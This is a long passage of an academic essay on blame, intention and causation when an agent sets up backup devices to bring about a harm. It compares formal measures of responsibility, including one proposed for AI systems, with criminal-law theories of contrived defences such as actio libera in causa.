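Suppose the agent installs two backups that work independently and are each 90% reliable. If it leaves the switch alone, the stock survives only if both backups fail, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The stock spoils with probability 0.99 without the cut and 1 with it, so the cut adds 0.01. A third such backup would reduce this to 0.001. Whether the backups are live or dormant makes no difference, because the measure depends only on the probability of spoilage and not on how it happens. Compared with leaving the stock alone, the whole plan raises that probability from 0 to 1, so the plan has a blameworthiness of 1.

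The other 0.99 could be attributed to the earlier acts. Suppose we judge each act as it comes and assume nothing about what the agent will do next. The first device raises the probability of spoilage from 0 to 0.9, the second raises it to 0.99, and the cut raises it to 1. These increases of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 add up to 1. But if the agent was certain all along that it would cut the power, the stock was going to spoil with or without either device. Installing them then adds 0 and 0, the cut adds 0.01, and the total for all the agent's acts is 0.01. Almost all the blame disappears because we judge each act by taking the agent's other acts as given.

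Comparing the act with *every* alternative partly solves this problem. If the agent could still have disarmed both devices at noon, then disarming them and leaving the switch alone would have brought the probability down to 0, and the cut scores 1. The figure of 0.01 therefore assumes that the devices could no longer be disarmed by then. An agent could also make sure of that in advance, or raise the cost of disarming them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner multiply δ by (N − extra cost of the alternative)/N, where N is larger than any of the costs and sets how much they count. If N is 10 and the agent has locked its devices away so that disarming them would cost it 8, the cut scores only 0.2. The formula treats costs the agent created the same as any others.

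Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent's blameworthiness for a harm is 0 if a backup was certain to bring it about anyway. They discuss a case adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which Jones poisons Smith. If Jones had not done so, Black, who wants Smith dead, would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness for the death is 0. They find this reasonable and add that nobody can be that certain in realistic cases. The result may be fair if Jones does not know that Black exists, but his blameworthiness would also be 0 if he had hired Black.

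Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework allows a better answer. They say in a footnote that it would also work if the agent chose a strategy for a sequence of actions instead of a single act. They also discuss a group of fishermen who together exhaust a fishery, each confident that the others will overfish whatever he does. Each fisherman may have a very low score, which they find disconcerting, so they suggest treating the group as a single agent, whose score is close to 1. The blame must then be divided among the fishermen, a problem that doesn't arise at the cold store because there is only one agent.

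### Does a backup take away the intention?

Basing blame on what the agent was trying to do does not fully avoid the problem of backups, because formal definitions of intention work by supposing that the outcome is guaranteed by other means. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants. If they were guaranteed to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them intending to make them grow. By contrast, a man who burns down his garage for the insurance, and destroys a neighbour's car in the process, would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect.

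Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has the same core. We hold some outcomes fixed at the values the act would give them and check whether an alternative becomes at least as good for the agent. The agent intends the outcomes in a minimal set that makes this true. Suppose our agent values the spoilage at 10 and the effort of cutting the power at −0.05. Without a backup, cutting the power yields 9.95 and leaving the switch alone yields 0. If we hold the spoilage fixed, leaving the switch alone yields 10 and becomes the better option, so the agent intends the spoilage.

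Suppose the agent also installs a timer that is certain to cut the power. Leaving the switch alone then yields 10 even before we fix anything, so the smallest set is empty and, on this test, the agent does not intend the spoilage when it cuts the power. This is partly right, because an agent that cared only about the stock would not bother to cut the power when the timer was certain to do so, and must have some further reason if it does. But the same reasoning applies to installing the timer. If the agent was certain to cut the power itself, it would still have had its 10 without the timer. On this test, then, the agent does neither act in order to spoil the stock, even though each is enough to spoil it.

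Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner nevertheless hold that Jones intends to kill Smith even when Black is certain to succeed. If Jones shares that certainty, this follows from their definition only if he would rather poison Smith than end up shooting him. Withholding the poison then becomes as attractive as using it only if we fix both that Smith dies and that Jones does not shoot, and because Smith's death is one of the things we have to fix, Jones intends it. Similarly, an agent intends the spoilage if it would rather cause the spoilage itself than leave it to the timer, perhaps because the timer would leave an entry in a log, but not if it has no preference between the two.

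With the two 90% backups, leaving the switch alone yields 9.9 and cutting yields 9.95, so the cut is still worth making. If the spoilage is held fixed, leaving the switch alone is again the better option, so the agent intends the spoilage without qualification, even though the same backups reduced its blameworthiness to 0.01. On this definition, adding backups does not gradually weaken intention, but it can remove intention entirely once the backups are certain to work.

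Ward and colleagues' final definition is more vulnerable to backups. It is meant to credit an agent with an intention only in the circumstances where the agent's act was meant to matter. In their example, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and the submarine wanders into the minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause this, since it would have happened regardless. They therefore look for the smallest sets of circumstances and outcomes in which guaranteeing the result would make an alternative just as good. For the agent with two 90% backups, the only circumstance that needs a guarantee is the one where both devices fail. So by this definition, the agent intended to cause the spoilage only in that one case in a hundred.

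As with blameworthiness, judging the whole course of conduct at once restores the expected answer, that the agent intended the spoilage. Ward and colleagues' framework allows a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of an entire policy. If the alternative is to leave the rival's stock alone entirely, the agent would switch to it only if the spoilage were guaranteed in every case. But the result depends on which alternatives we allow. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose a reference set, which may be "doing nothing" or whatever society regards as the moral choice. If the set also includes installing a perfectly reliable timer and going home, the agent has an alternative as good as its actual plan even with no outcome held fixed, so the test again finds no intention.

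### Beckers's definition for AI systems

Beckers's paper combines causation and probability. He aims to define responsibility in terms that apply to an AI system and that the system could use in its own decisions. On his general scheme, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed that it could have avoided being responsible by acting otherwise. For current AI systems, he takes control to mean that the program was running correctly. The definitions he compares differ in how they specify the causal and belief conditions.

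The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use a direct form of NESS for causation. For the belief condition, they ask whether the agent could have made it less likely that its own action would cause the outcome. For comparison, Beckers constructs a definition in the spirit of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. It uses Halpern's 2015 definition of causation, and its belief condition is whether the agent could have made *the outcome* less likely.

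The two belief conditions lead to different verdicts in a case with two assassins and a bomb. The first assassin has a switch that will set off the bomb, and the second thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will use it. The second has his own switch, and turning it on makes the explosion certain. But the bomb is wired so that if the first switch is on, the second switch causes the explosion when it is *off* and plays no part when it is on. By turning his switch on, the second assassin raises the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1 but lowers the probability that he will be a cause of it from 0.6 to 0.4. He turns his switch on, the first assassin leaves his off, and the bomb explodes. On Braham and van Hees's condition, the second assassin is not responsible, because he did what he could to avoid being a cause. Beckers rejects this verdict on the grounds that making the outcome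 more likely has to count for more than making it more likely that one causes it.

But the probability of the outcome cannot be all that matters. If each of the ten members of a firing squad is certain that the others will shoot, none of them raises the probability of the death, so nobody is responsible on the Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner version. Beckers finds this unacceptable too. His definition uses CNESS for causation and applies the two belief conditions in order. An agent whose action caused the outcome is responsible if some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or if some alternative would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

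Neither kind of backup weakens this test. If a backup is certain, the stock spoils with probability 1 whatever happens at the switch. The agent is still responsible under the second clause, because the cut was certain to be a cause of the spoilage and leaving the switch alone would not have been a cause. If the backup is less than certain, the cut raises the probability of spoilage, so the first clause applies.

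Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, on which backups again have some effect. The degree is the increase in the probability of the outcome plus α times the increase in the probability of causing it, where α is a weight he doesn't specify. The table gives the score of the cut at noon on each of the three graded measures. These scores apply if the only alternative was to leave the switch alone, at no extra cost.

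| Measure | No backup | One certain live backup | One certain dormant backup | Two live backups, each 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.37 on average |
| Degree of blameworthiness (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Degree of responsibility (Beckers) | 1 + α | α | α | 0.01 + α |

The average of 0.37 allows for the chance that one or both devices fail: 0.81 × 1/3 + 0.18 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1. Backups can remove the first term in the bottom row but never the second, so how much they protect the agent depends on α. A perfect backup halves the agent's score if α is 1 and removes about nine tenths of it if α is 0.1.

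Adding a backup doesn't weaken Beckers's yes-or-no definition of responsibility, because the definition treats every backup alike. An agent that cuts the power knowing that a storm is about to bring down the line is responsible on the same terms as one that built a timer as a backup. So is someone who causes an unavoidable death to save another life. Beckers can accept this because he regards responsibility as weaker than blame, and would leave costs and what the act prevented to a later definition of blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure also ignores where a backup came from, but with the opposite result, since the agent with the timer gets the same discount as the agent with the storm.

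## Why does the law refuse defences that defendants arrange for themselves?

None of the measures of responsibility in the last section depends on who made the backup. But when a defendant pleads a justification or an excuse, criminal lawyers do care whether he created the conditions for it. They have much less sympathy for a man who drinks so that he can kill in an irresponsible state than for one whose drink a stranger spiked, and they have several competing theories of why. The theories differ in what they require of the defendant's earlier act. A theory that requires the act to have caused the harm can cover the drinker, but not an agent whose timer never ran.

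### The rules on self-made defences

The Model Penal Code deals with the problem one defence at a time. Under section 2.09(2), a defendant who recklessly put himself where he would probably face coercion cannot plead duress to any charge. If he was only negligent, he loses the defence only for offences that require no more than negligence. Under section 3.02(2), a defendant who recklessly or negligently brought about an emergency cannot plead necessity, the defence of having chosen the lesser evil, to offences that require no more than that degree of fault. Under section 3.04(2)(b)(i), a person who provokes an attack with the purpose of causing death or serious injury may not use deadly force in self-defence during the same encounter.

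Robinson points out that the rule removing the necessity defence covers only recklessness and negligence. His arsonist, who starts a forest fire to get at his enemy's farm, therefore seems to keep a defence that a careless camper loses. The rule also leaves unclear what the defendant must have been careless about. If a defective muffler on the camper's vehicle throws off a spark that starts the fire, he may have been negligent about the muffler but not about the spark, the danger to the town or the need to burn a field.

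Some American states were stricter still when Robinson surveyed them in 1985. In Colorado, a defendant could plead necessity only if nothing he had done had led to the emergency, which would rule out even a blameless camper. Statutes in Texas and elsewhere denied self-defence to anyone who "provoked" the attack, and their wording could have covered a man whose neighbour attacked him in a rage over his choice of house paint. Ferzan reports in *Provocateurs* that the statutes changed little afterwards, and that most states still take away the right of self-defence more readily than the Code's drafters proposed.

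Germany has no general statutory rule on contrived defences. Under section 20 of its Criminal Code, a person acts without guilt if a mental disturbance at the time of the offence leaves him unable to see that the act is wrong or to act accordingly. Extreme drunkenness can be such a disturbance. Courts used the doctrine of *actio libera in causa* to convict people who had drunk themselves into that state, but in 1996 the Federal Court of Justice refused to apply it to drunken driving. The court reasoned that the offence consists in driving, and a person who is drinking is not yet driving. It also declined to treat the doctrine as an unwritten exception to section 20, because the constitution does not let courts extend criminal liability beyond the statute. The doctrine survives for crimes such as homicide. Where it does not apply, prosecutors can use section 323a, which makes it an offence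 to get intoxicated if the person then commits a criminal act and escapes conviction for it because of the intoxication. The maximum sentence is five years, but the sentence cannot exceed the penalty for the act itself.

In Canada, section 33.1 of the Criminal Code used to deny the defence of extreme intoxication to anyone who voluntarily became intoxicated and then committed a violent offence. The Supreme Court struck the section down in *R v Brown* (2022) because it allowed the conviction of people who could not have foreseen that they would lose control. Parliament replaced it within weeks. Under the current section, a person who commits violence in a state of self-induced extreme intoxication is guilty if taking the substance was a marked departure from the care a reasonable person would have shown. In deciding this, the court must consider whether it was foreseeable that the substance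 could produce such a state and lead the person to harm someone.

The German and Canadian statutes place the crime at different moments. Under Germany's section 323a, the crime is getting intoxicated, and what the drinker does afterwards determines whether he can be punished for it. Canada's section 33.1 treats the later violence as the crime and lets the fault in the drinking make up for the missing state of mind. Theorists are divided in much the same way.

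### Can the earlier act stand in for the later one?

The traditional view bases liability on the defendant's earlier act of arranging the defence. A man who has himself hypnotised so that he will murder his wife in a trance was in full control of himself when he went to the hypnotist, and the killing results from that act as a bullet's flight results from pulling the trigger. In *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*, Finkelstein and Katz (2008) quote the legal philosopher Michael Moore's version of the principle, which allows a court to search all of history for one moment at which the defendant acted voluntarily and with the required state of mind, as long as that act caused the harm in the way the law requires. Finkelstein and Katz raise a series of objections to this view. They think no single objection defeats it, but that together the objections seriously weaken it.

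Their first objection concerns conduct crimes, which consist in doing a particular thing, such as entering a building or driving. Suppose a burglar has himself shot from a cannon through the window of a jewellery shop. He arranged the shot voluntarily, but he was not acting voluntarily when he entered the building, so at no single moment did he do everything that burglary requires. Moore replies that people can commit such crimes by causing the relevant event, just as they kill by causing death. Finkelstein and Katz think this strains both ordinary language and morality, because causing a burglary is not the same as burgling. The German court relied on the same point in its ruling on drunken driving, so the objection has had practical effects.

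This objection does not arise in the cold store case, because spoiling a rival's stock is a result crime. But conduct crimes have an advantage there. If the law forbade cutting off another person's power regardless of the result, the agent would break that law at noon and the timer would be irrelevant.

Result crimes raise a further difficulty because the earlier act must be a *proximate* cause of the harm, meaning one close enough for the law to attribute the harm to it, and not merely a but-for cause. Lawyers usually hold that a later voluntary act breaks this link. A drunk man's movements are still voluntary, so his attack on the victim may break the link between his drinking and the death. An abnormal event can also break the link. In *People v. Decina* (1956), a New York court upheld the prosecution of a driver who knew he was prone to epileptic seizures, had one at the wheel and killed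 four girls. If he had not known of his condition, the seizure would have counted as abnormal and broken the link. Finkelstein and Katz object that causation is supposed to concern what happened, and that a seizure does not become less abnormal because the driver expected it.

The traditional view also makes attempts start early. A man who gets drunk in order to kill performs his last responsible act when he finishes drinking, so he should already be guilty of attempted murder, even if he falls asleep in the bar. If he changes his mind while drunk and goes home, he should get no credit for abandoning the attempt, because the view treats him once drunk like a bullet he has already fired. Some theorists accept part of this. Robinson would convict a man of attempted murder if he asked a hypnotist to make him kill his wife and the hypnotist went to the police instead. Alexander imagines a version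 of Decina who knows that his seizures come at ten, two and four o'clock, and who takes Dana, whom he wants dead, for a drive at two in a car with no airbag on her side. Alexander calls this an attempted homicide from the start. These verdicts seem right because both men, unlike the drinker who can still go home, have largely given up control over whether the killing happens.

A final objection is that a man who drinks to find the courage to kill may not yet intend to kill. He intends to acquire that intention, and Finkelstein and Katz doubt that this state of mind is enough for murder.

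### Keeping the defence and punishing the earlier act

Robinson also bases liability on the earlier act, but he lets the defence stand for the later one, so he can match the punishment to what the defendant had in mind when he committed the earlier act. He describes a man who knows that he always beats his wife after drinking, and that he beats her harder the more he drinks. One night the man decides to kill her, gets drunk at a bar to bring on the beating, and beats her to death without knowing what he is doing. Under the Model Penal Code he is guilty only of reckless homicide, because the Code treats drunken ignorance of a risk as recklessness. The Code would convict a second man of the same crime even if he had never beaten his wife before and had no idea that he might. Robinson would convict the first man of murder and the second of negligent homicide at most.

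The approach would also convict some people whom courts have felt obliged to acquit. In *Fain v. Commonwealth*, decided in Kentucky in 1879, a man with a disorder that made him violent when woken went to sleep armed in the public room of a hotel and killed someone when he was roused. The court thought he deserved some punishment but knew of no law under which to impose it. Robinson would convict him of reckless homicide for going to sleep there with a gun.

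Robinson's worry that losing the defence would discourage the arsonist from saving the town is less persuasive. Christopher (2011), in *Permissible Parts in Impermissible Wholes & Impermissible Parts in Permissible Wholes*, answers that the arsonist has a strong reason to save the town even without the defence, since he will face homicide charges if the townspeople die. Christopher thinks the better argument is that, if the arsonist is unjustified in burning the farm, a passer-by who helps him may be aiding an unjustified act, even though thousands of lives depend on it.

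Alexander goes further than Robinson and denies that contrived defences raise any theoretical problem. In his main example, Alice wants to flood Ben's farm, so she dynamites a dam upstream while standing beside a valve that can divert the river onto the farm. If she leaves the valve alone, the water will destroy a town. Diverting the river is clearly right, and Alexander thinks she may even have a duty to do it, because she put the town in danger. But breaching the dam was culpable because she did it to flood the farm, and being right to divert the river afterwards doesn't change that. He treats duress in the same way. Frank wants Frida dead, so he visits gangsters who also want her dead, hoping they will threaten to kill him unless he kills her. They make the threat, and he kills her. Frank has an excuse if we look only at the moment of the killing, but he is guilty of murder for going to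 the gangsters.

Finkelstein and Katz think that a theorist who judges each act separately ought to acquit a man who provokes an attack so that he can kill in self-defence. The usual account is that, by provoking the attack, he causes a death at a time when he has no defence. But the death he causes is a killing in self-defence, which is permissible, and it is hard to see how arranging a permissible act could be murder.

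This argument works less well against Alexander than against the traditional view, because in his examples the earlier act endangers someone who has done nothing to deserve it. Ben kept his claim to a dry farm even when the town came to need the water diverted. The argument is much stronger when the victim is a willing attacker, and in those cases Alexander leaves open whether the provocation is culpable at all.

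### The defendant as two people

Another theory treats the defendant as an accomplice of his later self. On this view, the man who visits the hypnotist helps a second person, himself in a trance, to commit burglary. An accomplice does not have to enter the building, so conduct crimes are no longer a problem. The theory also avoids the problems about attempts and abandonment, since one person can be an accomplice to a crime that another is free to call off.

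But the comparison fails in some cases. Finkelstein and Katz take one from the German theorist Joachim Hruschka, in which a witness takes a drug that will make him lie under oath while he is not responsible for his actions. If he had given the drug to another witness, neither of them would be guilty of perjury, because the one who lied would not be responsible and the one who supplied the drug would not have been under oath. So if we treat the drugged witness as two people, we have to acquit him.

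They also object that working with another person differs morally from working alone. If A pays B to kill C, A is already guilty of an attempt, because he has done everything he needs to do. If A spends the same money on weapons for his own use, he has probably not yet committed an attempt. We therefore cannot work out what a lone planner deserves by treating him as if he had worked with someone else.

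Hruschka's own theory does not need a second person. Under it, each of us has a primary duty, for example not to burn other people's property, and a secondary duty not to put ourselves in a position where we would have to burn it. Breaking the secondary duty is not itself a crime, but if harm follows, the person who broke it cannot rely on the excuse he created, much as a party to a lawsuit may not rely on a state of affairs he wrongly brought about. Hruschka calls this "extraordinary imputation". A man who takes a pill to make himself violently insane, and then kills the person he meant to kill, is responsible for the killing itself as though he had been sane.

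Finkelstein and Katz regard this as the most promising of the theories, but they note that it avoids the objections partly by stipulating that the ordinary rules on attempts, abandonment and states of mind do not apply to extraordinary imputation. Hruschka does not fully explain why they do not apply. He also gives no account of the theory's limits, so it is unclear why it would not condemn someone who buys a painting in order to destroy it. A German court has a more immediate reason to reject the theory, because section 20 contains no exception for self-made incapacity. The federal judges relied on this in 1996. This objection concerns who may make the rule, so it would not count against a legislature, or anyone else writing a rule from scratch, that included the exception.

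### Does the plan decide the status of its parts?

Finkelstein and Katz support Hruschka with an argument about threats. Most people think a homeowner may threaten to shoot a thief, even though he may not shoot anyone merely to protect a television. If so, it is hard to say why he may not back up the threat with a spring gun, a device that fires automatically at an intruder. Alexander argued in 1980 that an owner may keep his valuables on a dangerous mountain top, even if he knows a determined thief will die trying to reach them, and a well-advertised spring gun seems no worse. And if the owner is allowed to let the gun fire by itself, it is hard to see why he may not pull the trigger.

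Each step is plausible, but the conclusion permits the owner to do what we began by assuming he may not. Most readers will want to reject the last step, because once the threat has failed, shooting the thief achieves nothing and the owner has to decide afresh whether to kill. Finkelstein and Katz reply that a person can make himself almost as automatic as a spring gun by resolving to shoot and refusing to reconsider. They see no moral difference between committing oneself with a device and doing so with a resolution, so they accept the conclusion within limits. In their view, an otherwise wrongful act may become permissible as part of a justified plan, provided that the whole plan, including carrying out the threat, is proportionate to the interest it protects. Threatening a nuclear strike to keep people off a lawn, for example, would fail this test.

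In a contrived defence, by contrast, an act that would be permissible alone is part of a wicked plan. If a plan determines whether the acts within it are permissible, that act is wrong too. This explains why the provocateur does wrong when he shoots as well as when he taunts. Proportion also matters, so someone who starves himself until he has to steal a loaf of bread may deserve to keep his defence of necessity.

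Christopher's counterexamples combine a deterrent threat with a contrived defence. A warns B, "I will kill you if you steal my property." A knows that the warning will probably deter B, but hopes that it will provoke B into attacking so that A can kill in self-defence. B steals the property and attacks, and A kills B. Both the plan and the killing were permissible if we regard this as a deterrent threat that failed, but the plan was wicked and the killing was murder if we regard it as a contrived defence. In another version, A makes the threat in order to gain the permission to kill the thief that Finkelstein and Katz give to people whose threats fail. Christopher concludes that their principle gives no definite answer in these examples, but accepts that it may hold in the great majority of cases.

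They could answer that a plan's purpose decides which kind of plan it is. A wanted B dead, so the likelihood that the threat would deter B was an obstacle for A. This answer gives the right result in the first case, but it makes the verdict depend on a purpose that A can easily conceal, since an honest homeowner would have used the same words. A timer on a power supply raises the same problem, because its owner could say that it was there to enforce payment of an overdue bill.

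### Whom may a bystander help?

If a contrived defence is valid, other people have to respect it. Christopher uses this point against Robinson in an example where A points a fake gun at B, who reasonably believes she is about to die and reaches for a real one. A, who planned this, then draws a real gun and is about to shoot her first. A bystander who knows everything can shoot A, shoot B or do nothing. If A's self-defence is justified, as Christopher takes Robinson's approach to imply, the bystander must not stop A and may shoot only B. Yet B is innocent, and A will be guilty of murdering her. On the traditional view, A has lost the defence, so the bystander may shoot A, which seems the better answer.

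Robinson discusses a different self-defence case, in which a man sends a letter falsely claiming to have the recipient's stolen watch, knowing that the recipient has a violent temper and will attack him. Unlike B's attack, the recipient's is unjustified. Alexander makes this difference central. In his version of the trick, Bertha writes to Ben that she will kill him on sight, and when they meet, Ben draws his gun in terror and Bertha shoots him. Because Ben is innocent, Alexander thinks that Bertha's self-defence could at most be excused, not justified. So someone can keep Robinson's general approach and avoid the result Christopher objects to by denying that anyone is justified in killing an innocent person they have tricked.

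A deeper disagreement concerns provoked attackers who know what they are doing. In the film *Death Wish*, Charles Bronson's character poses as an easy victim so that he can shoot the people who try to rob him. Suppose his gun jams. Alexander holds that a bystander may shoot the muggers, because Bronson is less culpable than they are, whatever we think of his plan. If a bystander may defend him for that reason, Bronson may defend himself. Alexander compares him to a woman who walks through Central Park at night, ready to shoot a rapist. Even if she hopes that someone will attack her, she is less to blame than the man who does.

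Ferzan denies that relative blame settles the matter. She takes a case from an American judge's opinion, in which a white supremacist shouts racial abuse at a civil rights leader's funeral, the mourners rush at him, and he shoots several of them. The mourners do wrong by attacking, but Ferzan thinks he is not permitted to shoot them. On her account, someone who knowingly and unjustifiably creates the risk of an attack on himself gives up the right to defend himself against it, just as a person can give up a right to property. The mourners are still not entitled to attack him, so a bystander might have good reason to hold them back.

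Even when attackers were free to walk away, it may have been wrong to provoke them. For cases like *Death Wish*, Ferzan explains the wrong by comparing it to entrapment. Bronson puts people to a test they would not otherwise have faced so that he can judge and punish them, and a private person has no standing to do that in a reasonably well-run state. Her account fits the funeral better than Alexander's does, because it doesn't require us to show that the man with the gun is more to blame than the grieving people who rushed at him. She and Alexander are closer on *Death Wish*, since he accepts that Bronson's wish for an attack may make his plan culpable, but they disagree about whether Bronson therefore loses the right to defend himself.

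Neither side of this dispute helps the agent at the cold store. A bystander who knew about the timer would disarm it and keep the agent away from the switch.

### Which theories reach a timer that never ran?

Assume again that the agent would have cut the power at noon with or without the timer. The theories then give these results:

| Theory | What the earlier act must have done | Result for the agent with the timer |
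|---|---|---|
| Traditional: liability moves to the earlier act | Caused the harm | Not liable for the spoilage |
| The defendant is an accomplice of his later self | Helped the later self to commit a crime | Not liable if the cut is no crime |
| The defence stands and the earlier act is punished | Caused the harm | Liable for an attempt at most |
| Culpability is judged at each moment | Created a risk that the agent knew of | Culpable for the risk, but not for the spoilage |
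| A secondary duty not to create the defence | Created the plea | Answerable for the spoilage |
| The plan governs its parts | Belonged to a wrongful plan | Answerable for the spoilage |

Robinson's approach fails because, as Christopher explains, it requires the earlier act to be a but-for cause of the harm, and installing the timer was not. That leaves an attempt charge, which Robinson rejects for defendants who contrive their own defences because it would give a person intent on crime an easy way to reduce his liability.

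Even in the theorists' own examples, the but-for link depends on the unstated assumption that the defendant would not have caused the harm anyway. If the arsonist would have burned his enemy's farm openly out of hatred had there been no forest fire, the forest fire was not a but-for cause of the farm's destruction either. A court could still trace how the forest fire led to the farm fire, but no such chain connects a dormant timer to the spoiled stock.

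An agent that touches the switch only because the timer is in place is different, since without the timer there would have been no cut. But the objection about intervening acts is strongest against the traditional view in this case. Defenders of that view can say that a drunk man's attack does not break the causal chain because he was not responsible for it. The agent at the switch was sober and free, so its cut does break the chain. The agent should then be blamed for the cut, but under a but-for rule the cut did not cause the loss. Finkelstein and Katz notice a similar gap in the case of the drunk man, who may be acting voluntarily enough to break the chain but not responsibly enough to be blamed.

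The accomplice theory comes closer, because a person can be an accomplice even if their help was not necessary to the crime. But it still fails under a but-for rule, because the later self commits no crime for the earlier self to help with.

Alexander can condemn the agent without showing that it caused the loss, because he holds that culpability doesn't depend on whether harm results. The agent is culpable once it has set a device to ruin someone else's stock. Ferzan adds that a person who has unleashed a danger must stop it if he can, so the agent does a further wrong if it leaves the timer armed. On this view, however, the agent is responsible only for endangering the stock, not for its loss. An agent that was certain to make the cut can also object that the timer added no risk. To answer that objection, Alexander must hold that setting the timer was dangerous whatever else the agent was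 going to do.

Section 323a suggests how a legislature could adopt a version of this answer. Under that section, the later act is only a condition of punishment, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the drinking caused it. A statute could likewise make it an offence to set up a backup for a harm, punishable if the harm occurs. As in Germany, though, the conviction would be for the preparation, probably with a lower maximum sentence.

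Hruschka's theory adapts best, provided that a person can forfeit the claim "it would have happened anyway" as they can forfeit an excuse. The timer then only has to make a difference to the plea, not to the stock. It does, because without it the agent could not have said that the stock would have spoiled anyway. But if the agent installs two timers, either one would support the plea without the other. Neither is then a but-for cause of the plea, so the original problem recurs for the plea itself. To avoid this, the agent has to forfeit reliance on all of its own arrangements together, which means using a plan-level test to decide what it may plead.

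The same verdict follows, without tracing causes, from the view that a plan governs its parts. Cutting the power may look harmless alone, but it is wrong because it belongs to a plan to ruin the stock. The argument about spring guns also helps when the agent has set up no device but has resolved to come back and prop the doors open if the power is still on. If committing oneself by a resolution is morally the same as doing so with a machine, the agent cannot use its planned return as a defence any more than it could use a timer.

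Both of these theories depend on something being wrong with the earlier act, but a backup can be innocent. Suppose a demolition firm fits two charges, each sufficient to destroy a house, in case one fails to go off, and then demolishes the wrong house because of a mix-up over the address. The firm planned no wrong, and a duty not to manufacture excuses does not obviously cover a spare charge fitted for reliability. Yet the firm could hardly tell the owner that neither charge made any difference because the other would have destroyed the house anyway. A plan-level test gives the right answer here, because it removes both charges together, whatever the firm's reason for fitting the second.

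## Does the refusal extend from defences to causation itself?

The rules on self-made defences apply once the prosecution has proved its case. The provocateur has killed someone and meant to, so if the court bars his plea of self-defence, he is guilty of murder. But if a court barred every defence the agent at the cold store might raise, it still could not convict the agent under a but-for rule, because the agent has arranged for causation, an element of the offence, to be missing.

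Supporters of *actio libera in causa* apply the doctrine only to defences, and Christopher complains in his 2011 draft that they have never explained why. He compares two people who want an enemy dead. O buys her enemy a plane ticket, knowing that one flight in 500,000 crashes and hoping that this one will. It does, and the enemy dies, but O probably lacked the state of mind that homicide requires, or was too remote a cause. D contrives a situation in which she kills her enemy in self-defence. Under the doctrine, D is guilty of homicide and O is guilty of nothing. Christopher asks why only D should be held liable, when both planned a death and a way to escape conviction for it.

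The agent with the timer is legally in O's position but in other respects much closer to D. O's gift hardly endangered anyone, whereas the agent made sure the harm would happen and ruined the stock directly. An argument for leaving O alone may therefore not apply to the agent.

### Is a missing element different from a defence?

Christopher considers three explanations. One is that a person who contrives a defence plans to do something unlawful, while a person who avoids an element plans to do something lawful. He accepts this for excuses, because an excused act is still wrong. But a justified act is lawful, so the explanation doesn't work for people who contrive self-defence or necessity.

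Nor does he think the difference lies in the harm. Both enemies are dead, and O's victim, who attacked nobody, has the stronger complaint.

The most promising explanation is the principle of legality, on which courts may punish people only for what the law had already made a crime. To convict O, a court would have to ignore part of the definition of homicide, whereas to convict D it only has to withhold a defence. Christopher replies that the same condition can be part of the offence in one jurisdiction and a defence in another. California defines murder as an "unlawful" killing, so the absence of a justification is part of the offence there, while elsewhere self-defence is purely a defence. He imagines someone who contrives to kill one victim in each kind of jurisdiction, both times in self-defence. If the legality principle protects everyone whose conduct lacks an element of the offence,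 she is guilty of murder in one place and of nothing in the other, although she did the same thing to both victims. If she is guilty in both, a missing element doesn't always prevent conviction, and the principle can't explain why O goes free.

Christopher finds the same difficulty in offences that always refer to a defence. Provocation, for example, reduces murder to voluntary manslaughter. Suppose a killer contrives to be provoked and the prosecutor charges only manslaughter. If the court disregards the provocation because she contrived it, an element of manslaughter is missing and she escapes that charge as well. He notes that Robinson's approach avoids this by letting the provocation stand.

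Some jurisdictions treat abandoning an attempt as a defence, and abandonment may also show that the person never firmly intended the crime. Someone who plans from the start to abandon an attempt therefore seems less blameworthy the more carefully she plans the abandonment, whereas the doctrine assumes the opposite about contrivers.

The commentary to the Model Penal Code concedes that no certain principle determines whether a condition belongs in the definition of a crime or among the defences. Christopher concludes that limiting the doctrine to defences is arbitrary. We could remove the arbitrariness by extending the doctrine to the elements that define a crime or by abolishing it. He sees some appeal in extending it, but thinks this would make it very hard to tell a culpable contriver from an honest person trying to stay within the law. Abolition would avoid that problem, but he doubts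 that anyone could accept it, because so many people share the intuition behind the doctrine.

DeGirolami (2009), in *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils*, suggests a reason why justifications might be special. In his example, Joe has been drinking with his partner Jane, and she ends up with a serious head wound. She says he stabbed her with a broken bottle, and he says she fell. He cannot reach a telephone, so he drives her to hospital while drunk. DeGirolami would presume that Joe cannot plead necessity to the drunk-driving charge if his own deliberate or reckless crime directly caused the emergency. Joe could still rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that the harm he prevented clearly and substantially outweighed the harm he risked. DeGirolami argues that calling an act justified means saying it does not deserve punishment, and that we cannot judge this properly if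 we ignore a crime that made the act necessary.

This answers Christopher better than the argument from wrongfulness did, because it applies specifically to justifications. But it doesn't support disregarding the timer, since whether the cut caused the spoilage is not a question about desert. That doesn't mean a court must accept a manufactured gap in causation, because there may be reasons other than DeGirolami's for looking at how a situation arose.

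### Elements that a defendant cannot remove

Courts and legislatures already stop defendants from relying on the absence of some elements of an offence. Christopher's example is wilful ignorance. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove into the United States from Mexico with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment of his car. The offences required knowledge, and he denied knowing the drug was there. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the jury could treat a deliberate effort to avoid learning the truth as equivalent to knowledge.

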